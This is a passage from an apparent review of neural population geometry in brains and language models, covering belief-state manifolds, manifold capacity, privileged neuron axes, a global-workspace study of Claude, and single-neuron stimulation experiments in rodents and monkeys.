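Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on other sources with hidden steps. For one of these, the belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, inside the triangle. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the pattern from arbitrary data.

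A second source has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. The transformer represented these states differently, although the researchers could recover the geometry only by combining the activations of all its layers. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

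The theory is harder to test in large models because nobody knows the hidden steps behind ordinary text. Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models represent beliefs on manifolds and that moving along these manifolds changes behaviour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) give a reason for caution in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." In a belief triangle, an even split between two days lies halfway between their corners, but when the sentence favoured neither day, Llama's activations stayed in line with one of them and moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the circle.

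### How many categories a layer can separate

Circles and triangles describe single concepts, but a measure called manifold capacity applies to any set of categories. SueYeon Chung and Larry Abbott explain it in a 2021 review of neural population geometry. An image classifier produces a different activation vector for each photograph of a dog, and together these vectors form the dog manifold. Capacity is the largest number of categories per neuron that a linear readout can still separate correctly when many categories are sorted at random into two groups.

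If every dog produced the same vector, the category would be a single point, and a large layer of N neurons could separate about 2N such points. Variation within a category lowers this number. Suppose each category extends very far in D directions. The readout has to ignore all of these directions, or part of a category will end up on the wrong side. With P categories, this uses up PD of the N dimensions, and the readout has to separate the categories' centres in the dimensions that remain. So P can be at most 2(N − PD), which gives

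P/N = 2 / (1 + 2D).

A layer of 1,000 neurons could separate 2,000 points, 667 long lines, or 95 categories that each extend without limit in ten directions. Real categories extend only a limited distance, so if they extended in ten directions, the layer could separate between 95 and 2,000 of them.

In 2020 Uri Cohen, Chung and colleagues found that capacity rose from the early to the late layers of trained image classifiers, as the manifolds became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated with one another. This qualifies Rigotti and colleagues' work on mixed selectivity, in which more dimensions meant more possible readouts. Extra dimensions help when they separate conditions, but they make readout harder when they spread out a single category.

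Capacity is a clear example of a population property. It doesn't depend on which neurons carry the activity, because rotating the whole activation space leaves it unchanged. But it measures what a linear readout could do, which may differ from what the next layer does.

### Layers as time steps

A transformer layer that applies the rule g changes the residual stream from x to x + g(x), which has the same form as one small step of dx/dt = f(x) in the dynamical view of the brain. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts treated the layers as moments in time. They found that single units of the residual stream changed smoothly from layer to layer, although single units have no special status there. The changes grew larger in later layers. In a low-dimensional space, the state followed a curved path, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.

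The analogy lets researchers borrow tools from neuroscience, such as plotting trajectories, measuring their speed and checking whether a disturbed state returns to its path. However, some of the trajectories' smoothness comes from the network's design. If a layer adds a vector one-tenth as long as the current state and at right angles to it, the old and new states still have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

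The larger problem is that each layer has its own weights, so the rule g changes at every step. Suppose one layer moves a state halfway to 1 and the next moves it halfway to −1. The first layer leaves a state of 1 unchanged, but the second moves it to 0. Attractors and the fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks depend on applying the same rule repeatedly, but a transformer has only a few dozen layers and applies each one once.

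The order of tokens may be a better counterpart to time. In Shai and colleagues' theory, the same rule combines each belief state with the next symbol to produce a new belief state, just as dx/dt = f(x, u) combines a state with an input. But at each token the transformer uses the activations of all the earlier tokens, rather than carrying a single state forward.

### A global workspace in Claude

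The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed it into a theory about neurons. In this theory, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where the other processors can access it.

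Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final vector at the same token and at later ones, and averages these effects over a thousand prompts. Combined with the model's usual last step, the average gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at that layer. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes Claude more likely to say that word, now or later. The J-space is the set of points that can be reached by summing a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation vector never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

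When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens gave "Soccer" a high score just before the answer. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. In a larger test, they split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept's J-space part for another's put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

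This is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. Their other tests are more informative. With the J-space suppressed, Claude still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. When continuing a passage about the past, it used the right tense although "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events had happened. Claude can therefore use information that is not in the J-space, much as people use grammar without thinking about it.

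The theory also led to a new training method. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. The researchers report that the training improved Claude's behavior, and that removing the new representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture. The brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops, while Claude's broadcasting happens in a single pass through its layers. Claude has no obviously separate processors, and it is unclear whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as the theory says they do in the brain. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the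 report changed partly in response to their questions.

### Does the network use the shape?

The main objection to geometric explanations is that they may describe a shape without explaining how the network produces or uses it. Hu and colleagues add that an intervention can show that something matters without showing what it does. Engels and colleagues showed that changing a day's position on the circle changes the model's answer, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle.

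Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The answer emerges at layer 18, but a circular representation of it appears only around layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", and when they copied them the other way, it tended to answer 14. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

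Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, offer evidence that the shape matters. They fitted a smooth curve through Llama's average activations for the seven days and compared moving along it with moving in a straight line. If the days lay on a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, far from any day. Steering along the straight line made Llama's answers jump between days that are not neighbours, while steering along the curve moved them through the days in order. Over four tasks, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to Llama's normal outputs than those along the straight line. They also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the path they found bent much as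 the curve does.

Gupta and colleagues object that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, where the activations translate almost directly into the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days, as if Llama represented the weekdays as seven separate states and not as a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle also records the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that such shifts were small and that "notably dusty" caused similar ones. Moving halfway to the next day changed Llama's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They note that weekdays take only seven values, so a continuous quantity such as colour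 might behave differently.

Feucht and colleagues' result only partly undermines the geometric view, because Llama's addition also uses circles. At layer 18, Llama represents the sum by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and so suit decimal arithmetic. The 28 neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum's position on one circle. The explanation therefore needs both the shape and the neurons, since looking only at the shape of the calendar concepts would have suggested the wrong calculation.

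## Whether single neurons mark meaningful axes

Much of the geometry that researchers find in brains and networks, including circles, belief triangles and manifold capacity, would survive a rotation of the whole state space. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, and a linear readout can still recover the same variables with new weights, but each neuron's tuning changes. If any rotated set of axes described the activity as well as the neurons do, single neurons would be arbitrary coordinates. But if neurons line up with meaningful variables more often than expected by chance, their tuning is evidence about how the system works.

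Suppose two neurons respond to a drink that can be small or large, and plain or sweet. Neuron 1 fires ten spikes for a large drink and neuron 2 fires ten for a sweet one. The table shows their rates before and after a 45-degree rotation, with a constant 7.1 then added to neuron 1's rate because rates cannot be negative.

| Drink | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
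| Small, plain | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Large, plain | 10 | 0 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Small, sweet | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Large, sweet | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The four points form the same square in both cases. A readout can recover the size from the rotated rates by adding them, subtracting 7.1 and dividing by 1.41. Yet someone recording one cell at a time would report a size cell and a sweetness cell in one animal and two mixed cells in the other.

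A network has a privileged basis if its structure makes features tend to line up with certain axes. In a brain, the candidate axes are the individual neurons.

### Do cortical cells come in types?

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) looked for cell types in the parietal cortex of rats. The rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and reported it by choosing one of two ports. One way to test for types is to represent each cell as a vector whose entries are how strongly the cell depends on the choice and on the sense involved. If cells come in types, the vectors cluster. If each cell mixes the variables at random, the vectors spread out like randomly drawn ones.

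Raposo and colleagues designed new tests for their recordings and concluded that the neurons did not fall into categories. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) report in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that cells responding only to the choice or only to one sense were rare, but that a linear readout could easily decode both the choice and the sense from the population. The population's activity also varied along different dimensions during the decision and during the movement. Raposo and colleagues suggest that one network serves both purposes and that the rest of the brain reads it according to what the animal needs at the time.

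Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, came to the opposite conclusion about the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. They recorded from it during a task that combined perceptual decisions with decisions about reward. The 2017 preprint, by Hirokawa, Vaughan and Kepecs, describes discrete groups of cells that match the variables in a model of the rats' choices, such as reward size, the rat's confidence and the integrated value of an option. The published paper adds that cells projecting to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, carry a selective and sustained signal of integrated value. This is the better evidence for types, because the experimenters defined that group by its wiring rather than its responses, whereas a clustering program will return clusters even from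 data that have none.

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, addressed that weakness by grouping the cells twice, once without the task variables and once with them. If the code is categorical, the two groupings should agree, and they measured this agreement with a score that corrects for chance. They too report a categorical code in the orbitofrontal cortex.

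Some findings about orbitofrontal cortex hold whether or not its neurons fall into distinct types. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, re-examined an earlier finding in mice that different layers of the area represent different decision variables. The original analysis had assigned one variable to each neuron. When the new analysis allowed each neuron to encode several, the layers still differed in the same way. This strengthens the finding about layers, but it also means the finding is not evidence for single-variable neurons.

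The rat studies used different areas, tasks and tests, so they do not contradict each other directly. Mixing seems to vary across the cortex. Vaccari and colleagues cite two studies in which prefrontal cells showed more non-linear mixing than parietal cells. They also describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements. Separate groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, but within each group the cells mixed the side of the body with whether the patient was imagining or attempting to move. An area can therefore have separate groups of cells for one variable and random mixtures of others.

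Vaccari and colleagues warn that a seemingly selective cell may be a mixed cell tested with too few variables, and that whether a cell counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter lists. In the table, the rotated neuron 2 responds to size plus sweetness. It looks mixed if the list contains size and sweetness, but if the rat cares about the drink's overall value, the cell represents that single variable. A test of whether neurons mark meaningful axes therefore needs a list of meaningful variables fixed in advance, or some criterion that does not depend on the experimenter's list.

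### Face cells and their axes

Face cells appear to offer the clearest example of neurons that mark axes. In 2017 Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described faces as points in a space with many dimensions and found that each face cell's firing rate was proportional to a face's position along a single axis. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* gives the scale of the experiment as 205 neurons in two macaques, 2,000 faces and a space of 50 dimensions. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the code as

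r = c · f + c₀,

where f lists the face's features, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Some features describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others describe the texture of the face once differences in shape have been removed.

Suppose faces had only two features and a cell's firing rate was 10 plus the dot product of the face with the axis (0.6, 0.8). The faces (5, 0) and (1, 3) differ a lot, but both give 13 spikes per second, because the difference between them is at right angles to the axis. Chang and Tsao found that real cells show this flat tuning at right angles to their axes. About 200 cells were enough to reconstruct the face the monkey was seeing.

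Finding that each cell has a single preferred axis does not show that those axes are privileged. Any cell whose response is a weighted sum of features has a single axis, given by its weights. Rotating a population of such cells would produce another population with one axis per cell, which would encode faces equally well. The finding does rule out cells that respond most to one particular face and less to faces further from it in any direction. Whether the axes are privileged depends on whether cells share them. A few shared axes would be privileged, but if each cell has its own axis and these point in all directions, none is, however clean the tuning of each cell. *Temporal multiplexing* describes a preferred axis specific to each cell, whereas *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study of another visual area, describes the same work as showing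 about 50 axes that the cells share.

A cell's axis may not be constant. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face cells at first use the same axis for faces as for other objects, then switch to a different axis for faces about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. The axes for objects point towards faces in general, which helps with detecting a face, while the later axes vary more between cells. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the original paper, reject the claim that it cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They note that researchers had long proposed population codes for this purpose, so a single cell devoted to one face was a weak alternative to test against.

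### Comparing the axes of different systems

Common measures for comparing brains with artificial networks cannot detect whether one system's axes are rotated relative to the other's. Linear regression, for example, can rotate one system's activity to match the other's. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports that, by the usual measures, image networks resemble all three of the main visual pathways in the human brain. A measure that is sensitive to the axes finds clear alignment with the ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, and much weaker alignment with the other two.

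*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tuning is arbitrary in several brain systems and in networks trained on natural sensory inputs. If neurons were arbitrary coordinates, two individuals could have the same geometry but unrelated tuning. Khosla and colleagues found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. These axes also needed fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage. The result does not depend on a list of variables, so it avoids the problem of the drink's value. But it does not establish what the axes mean, since two animals could share an axis that no experimenter can name.

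### Why a rotation may be costly

Khosla and colleagues' finding needs an explanation, because networks with no information about the importance of faces or food develop many of the same axes as brains. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) offer one in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* Many changes to the neurons in a simple model network leave its computation unchanged. For example, one can double a neuron's rate and halve its outgoing weights, swap two neurons along with their connections, or rotate the activity and adjust the next layer's weights. Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few biological facts remove this freedom. Spikes and strong synapses use energy, which fixes the scale of rates and weights. Long axons take up space, which favors placing similarly tuned cells near one another. Rotation takes more energy mainly because firing rates cannot fall below zero.

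In the drinks table, if the four drinks are equally common, the original pair of neurons fires 10 spikes on average in total, and the rotated pair fires 14.1. The rotated pair fires more because the rotation would give neuron 1 a negative rate for the small, sweet drink, so a constant must be added to raise that rate to zero. Energy limits alone can also favour some axes over others, unless the limit is on the sum of the squared rates. That sum is the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change.

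Which code uses fewer spikes depends on which combinations occur. If small, sweet drinks never appear, neuron 1 needs no constant, and the rotated pair, which mixes the variables, averages 9.4 spikes over the other three drinks, while the original pair averages 10. According to Whittington and Dorrell, separate neurons for separate variables emerge only when the inputs fill the corners of the square well enough, a property they call "square-ness". They think this explains when the regular firing pattern of grid cells warps towards a reward.

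They also argue that tuning can reveal which procedure a network uses. Suppose four points sit at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, and a third coordinate differs between the classes by an amount Δ. When Δ is large, a small trained network represents the points with two neurons that respond to the third coordinate. When Δ is small, it uses four neurons, one for each point. Devon Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, attributed the change to differences in how fast the network learns each solution, while Whittington and Dorrell show that penalizing energy use also produces it. Under either explanation, the individual neurons are enough to tell which solution the network found.

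In that example with a small Δ, each neuron responds to a combination of two coordinates, so it is a mixed cell by Rigotti and colleagues' definition. Symmetry-breaking therefore implies that neurons line up with whatever the solution uses, which may be combinations of variables when the task requires them, rather than one simple variable per neuron. This makes the argument compatible with the mixed cells of the prefrontal cortex, but also harder to refute unless someone works out the most efficient solution before looking at the recordings. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where nobody knows what procedure the brain uses.

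Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether good axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers of two designs on a standard set of small pictures. They trained some to match the neurons of a reference network in a given layer as closely as possible, and others to match them as little as possible. For every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified pictures more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because their measure of matching also depends on the population's geometry, so the networks trained to differ from the reference may have lost useful information along with the axes.

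### Neurons as axes in language models

The argument about non-negative rates has a close equivalent in transformers. Each block of neurons applies a non-linear function to every neuron separately. Rotating the activity before applying the function gives a different result from rotating it afterwards, so the neurons' activations have a privileged basis. A matrix of weights then mixes the activations into the block's output, which has no such basis.

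Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford, argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this difference misled earlier researchers. Studies comparing neurons with dictionary features had often used the blocks' outputs as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations to look for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose the right form of a verb, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

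To find the circuit, they score each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the paired sentences by its effect on the gap between the two verbs' logits. If a neuron has activity 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the gap, it scores 0.4. They estimate the effect from a simplified copy of the network that fixes each non-linear step at its value for the current sentence. Then they keep the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their average activity and run the original network.

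Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs that performed equally well. With the improved scoring, about 200 of Llama's more than 450,000 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and disabling them removed almost all of it. The circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, but they avoided a dictionary's reconstruction errors and didn't require training one. In the version of Llama tuned for conversation, Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that carry the step from a city to its state, a step that had appeared in Anthropic's attribution graph for Dallas. Steering these neurons changed the answer.

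The gap between activations and outputs is strong evidence that the neurons are not arbitrary coordinates, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. A polysemantic neuron can still matter to verb agreement, and if superposition holds, no rotation could give every feature its own neuron. Arora and colleagues' result therefore supports using neurons to trace a particular computation more than it supports treating them as units of meaning.

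The residual stream can also acquire meaningful axes if training restricts rotation. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, single coordinates of the stream often correspond to natural concepts. Rotating the stream would replace most of the zeros in the weights with nonzero values, which the training does not allow. This constraint is an engineered version of the wiring costs in Whittington and Dorrell's argument. One online replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, warns that the procedure for extracting circuits from these models can misrepresent how they work.

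### A test that could decide

For artificial networks, a small change to Srivastava and colleagues' experiment would come close to settling the question. One group of networks would learn to match the activations of a reference network's neurons, and another would learn to match a randomly rotated copy of those activations, with constants added where needed to keep the values above zero. Both targets would contain the same information and have the same geometry. If the rotated group classified pictures worse, only the axes could explain the difference, whereas equal performance would mean that the axes were irrelevant to it.

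In brains, the experimenter would record from the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex of the same rats during one task that varies size, sweetness, effort and timing independently. They would fix the list of variables beforehand, including combinations such as value, and score each neuron by how few of them predict its firing. They would then compare these scores with those of simulated cells that mix the variables at random but have realistic rates and noise. Randomly rotated activity would be too easy a comparison, because real neurons have non-negative rates and their own noise, and rotation disturbs both. If the orbitofrontal cells need fewer variables than the simulated ones, in new animals as well as the original ones, their axes are meaningful, and if the parietal cells do no better than the simulation, theirs are arbitrary with respect to that list. Together, these results would confirm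 both Hirokawa and colleagues and Raposo and colleagues, and the answer would depend on the brain area. If both areas gave the same answer, the earlier disagreement probably came from the tasks or the tests.

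## What happens when one neuron or a small group is stimulated

Tuning alone does not show that a neuron influences behaviour, so experimenters also make neurons fire and see whether the animal acts differently. Early experiments on perception excited an unknown number of cells at once. Later ones stimulated a single cell or a chosen and counted group, and small numbers of cells were enough to change behaviour.

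### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

Neighbouring cells in MT, the motion area of the monkey's visual cortex, tend to prefer the same direction, and the preference shifts from one small column of cells to the next. A weak current from an electrode tip should therefore excite mostly cells with similar preferences. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome applied such a current while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. On half of the trials, in random order, the electrode delivered 200 pulses per second while the dots were on the screen.

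Newsome and colleagues report that the current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it made them choose the stimulated cells' preferred direction more often. In one experiment the current affected choices as much as making another 7.7 per cent of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in another the equivalent was 20.1 per cent. Since a monkey's threshold could be around 6 per cent, the current could outweigh motion that was easy to see.

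At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, the current pushed the choices in opposite directions. The current had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells covered.

An earlier study suggested that a current of this size directly excites cells within about 85 micrometres of the tip. A sphere of that radius would hold about 260 neurons at a density of 100,000 per cubic millimetre, but this is only a rough guide to the number excited directly. Those cells may also have excited others through their synapses. Newsome and colleagues knew the preferred directions only along the electrode's path, not in the columns to either side. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, add that electrical stimulation generally excites cells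 scattered over a large area, and the experimenter cannot tell their types or how many spikes they fire. The MT experiment shows that a cluster of similarly tuned cells influences a judgement, but not how many of them are needed.

### Spikes in a single cell

In 2004 Michael Brecht and colleagues removed the doubt about how many cells were being stimulated by using a fine glass pipette to stimulate one cell at a time in the motor cortex of rats. A train of spikes in one pyramidal cell produced a long series of small movements of several whiskers, and the effect was much greater in awake rats than in anaesthetised ones.

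Brecht (2009), in *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*, compares these cortical cells with the motor neurons of the facial nucleus, which drive the whisker muscles directly. Each spike in a motor neuron causes a brief twitch, usually of one whisker, after a fixed delay. The cortical spikes acted in combination, and their number mainly affected how soon the movement began, while their rate affected its size and direction. An earlier summary of the work, *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement*, reports that pyramidal cells and inhibitory cells moved the whiskers in opposite directions.

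Arthur Houweling and Brecht then tested in 2008 whether a rat could feel the activity of one cell. They trained rats to lick when an electrode stimulated barrel cortex, the area that receives signals from the whiskers, and lowered the current until the rats were reporting very weak pulses. They then mixed in two other kinds of trial. In one, a pipette made a single neuron fire about 14 spikes. In the other, called a catch trial, they gave no stimulation, so any lick was a false alarm.

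The rats licked more often when the single cell fired than on catch trials. On average the spikes caused a response in about 5 per cent of trials, though the effect varied greatly from cell to cell. Cells that were probably excitatory had weak effects, and cells that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable ones. The rats' reaction times were long and irregular.

An effect this small is hard to establish for any one cell. If a rat licked on 20 per cent of catch trials and 25 per cent of stimulated ones, with 50 trials of each kind, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 8 percentage points. Knauer and Stüttgen explain that experimenters calculated their statistics across many cells because a behaving animal completes too few trials with each one. The average is evidence that single cells can affect behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular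 cell does.

The average effect does not require the rat to treat the stimulated cell as special, either. A barrel column has about 10,000 neurons. Suppose each fires independently, once a second on average, and the rat licks whenever the column's total over a fifth of a second is unusually high. That total averages 2,000 spikes, with a standard deviation of about 45. If the rat licks on 20 per cent of catch trials, 14 extra spikes would raise the rate to about 30 per cent. If the cells' firing were instead weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.01, the standard deviation would be about 450 and the extra spikes would raise the rate by less than one percentage point. The measured effect lies between these two increases, so a rat that simply added up spikes might produce it.

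However, simple addition would not explain why a cell's type and the timing of its spikes matter. Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues varied the pattern of spikes in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation* (2014). Rats detected stimulation of an excitatory cell more easily when its spikes were irregular and less frequent, but the number of spikes made no difference. Inhibitory cells again had larger effects, which depended only on how irregular the spikes were.

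The result also does not hold everywhere in the whisker system. *Behavioral detectability of single-cell stimulation in the ventral posterior medial nucleus* (Voigt, Brecht and Houweling, 2008) reports the same test in the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals to the cortex. About 250 neurons there represent each large whisker, far fewer than in the cortex, so each cell might be expected to matter more. Stimulation added about 18 spikes to a cell's usual two or three, but the rats responded no more often than on catch trials. Voigt and colleagues infer that the code in the thalamus is spread over more cells. The negative result also makes it less likely that the rats stimulated in the cortex were responding to a side effect of the pipette and its current.

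In these experiments the rats had learned to report stimulation of the brain. Tanke, Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, instead tested whether stimulating one cell could help a rat detect a faint touch on a whisker. Making a single inhibitory cell fire improved detection without increasing false alarms. Most excitatory cells made no difference, but a few in the deep layers, which responded strongly to the whisker, had a large effect. The researchers suggest that the rest of the brain gives extra weight to these deep cells and to inhibitory cells. This resembles Barlow's lower envelope principle, in which the most sensitive cells set the threshold, although an inhibitory cell might also work by changing the activity of its neighbours.

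### Counting the cells in a group

Optogenetics made it possible to stimulate particular kinds of cell by giving them a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then shining light on them. Huber and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Optical Microstimulation in Barrel Cortex Drives Learned Behaviour*, put the gene into a small fraction of the excitatory cells in the upper layers of the mouse's barrel cortex. A freely moving mouse put its snout into a central port and then had to choose the left port if the experimenters had stimulated its cortex and the right port if they had not. Bright flashes in the arena on every trial masked the stimulating light, so the mouse could not use it as a visual cue.

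After training, the mice could detect a single spike in each of about 300 neurons. When the light evoked five spikes in each cell over a quarter of a second, about 60 neurons were enough. Both stimuli evoked roughly 300 spikes, which suggests that the mice responded to the total number. This seems to conflict with Doron and colleagues' finding that the number of spikes did not matter, but their spikes all came from one cell, while Huber's came from many cells firing together.

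Huber and colleagues had to estimate how many cells had fired, but Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) counted them during the experiment in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* They split a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at a chosen cell in the mouse's barrel cortex, while filming the cells with calcium imaging. On average only about 46 per cent of the targeted cells responded, so counting targets would have given more than twice the true number.

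The experimenters first excited the whole area with a bright light and rewarded the mice whether or not they licked. Over several days they dimmed the light and made the reward depend on licking. They then switched to laser spots on 200 cells, and finally to subsets of between 100 and 5 cells. Mice licked on 88 per cent of trials with 200 target cells and on 11 per cent of catch trials. About 14 active cells were enough for the mice to notice, and detection levelled off at about 37. The mice needed fewer active cells as they learned.

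Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells for how well they took up the light-sensitive protein, not for their tuning, and did not try to use the same cells every day. The mice had therefore learned to notice almost any small burst of extra activity in the area. The result supports the view that a few active cells can carry a message, as Barlow's second dogma requires, but it doesn't test his claim that each cell's firing has a definite meaning.

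### Choosing cells by what they respond to

In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to respond differently to stripes at two orientations, then stimulated cells in the visual cortex that responded most strongly to one orientation or the other. The mice made the correct response for that orientation even when the screen showed no stripes. Once the number of stimulated cells passed a threshold, many other cells that responded most to the same orientation began to fire, and the activity resembled the response to real stripes. Smaller groups in layer 5, one of the deep layers, worked as well as larger groups in the upper layers.

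Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues looked for what they called pattern-completion cells, which activate a whole ensemble when they fire. Stimulating two of these cells improved a mouse's performance in a visual task. It could also produce the correct response without a visual stimulus, as long as the rest of the ensemble became active. Stimulating cells that were not selective for the task's stimuli made performance worse.

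Hebb expected cell assemblies to behave this way. Calcium imaging showed that the two neurons recruited a much larger group of their neighbours. Without it, an experimenter watching only the mouse's behaviour would have concluded that two neurons were enough to produce a visual choice. The experimenters had selected these two cells for their ability to recruit the rest, so the cells were not interchangeable with any other pair.

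### Moving activity along a line attractor

Stimulation can also test claims about population dynamics. In the two-neuron memory described earlier, a push to the sum of the two activities lasts and a push to their difference fades. Amit Vinograd, David Anderson and colleagues (2024) tested the same prediction in the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that controls aggression, among other things. They recorded neural activity in a male mouse with its head held still while it watched other mice fight, and fitted a dynamical model to the recordings. The fitted model had an approximate line attractor, along which activity decayed very slowly, and they used the model to identify the cells that contributed most to it.

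When Vinograd and colleagues stimulated a few attractor cells with light, the population's activity moved along the line and stayed there after the light went off. Further pulses moved it further, as expected if the network adds up its inputs. When they instead stimulated cells that pushed the activity away from the line, it soon returned. The lasting activity could have come from slow recovery within each stimulated cell rather than from interactions between cells. To test for interactions, they stimulated cells one at a time and found that attractor cells influenced one another more than they influenced other cells. The attractor was also more stable in mice where these interactions were stronger.

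Here the dynamical view predicted what stimulation would do, a test that recordings of rotations in motor cortex could not provide. The result is harder to fit with Barack and Krakauer's claim that particular cells and connections are secondary, because the experimenters needed to know which cells to excite, and the connections between those cells help explain why the activity lasted. The experiment measured neural activity, not fighting, so it does not show whether moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

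### The response of the surrounding cells

Exciting one cell also affects its neighbours, and recent studies disagree about how. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to stimulate 54 excitatory cells, one at a time, in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice. Within about an eighth of a second, roughly 15 per cent of the other recorded cells fired more and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Only 5 to 8 per cent of nearby excitatory cells connect directly to one another, so much of the effect probably travelled through chains of cells.

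The other cells' response grew roughly as the target cell's spike count to the power of 0.3, so doubling the spikes raised the response by only about 23 per cent. A computer program could identify which of up to ten target cells the experimenters had stimulated from the activity of the other cells alone. In several experiments, the researchers had to discard a large fraction of the most informative cells before the program failed. Ribeiro and colleagues think that the cortex operates near a critical state, in which small disturbances neither die out at once nor spread without limit. Simulated networks in that state behaved similarly.

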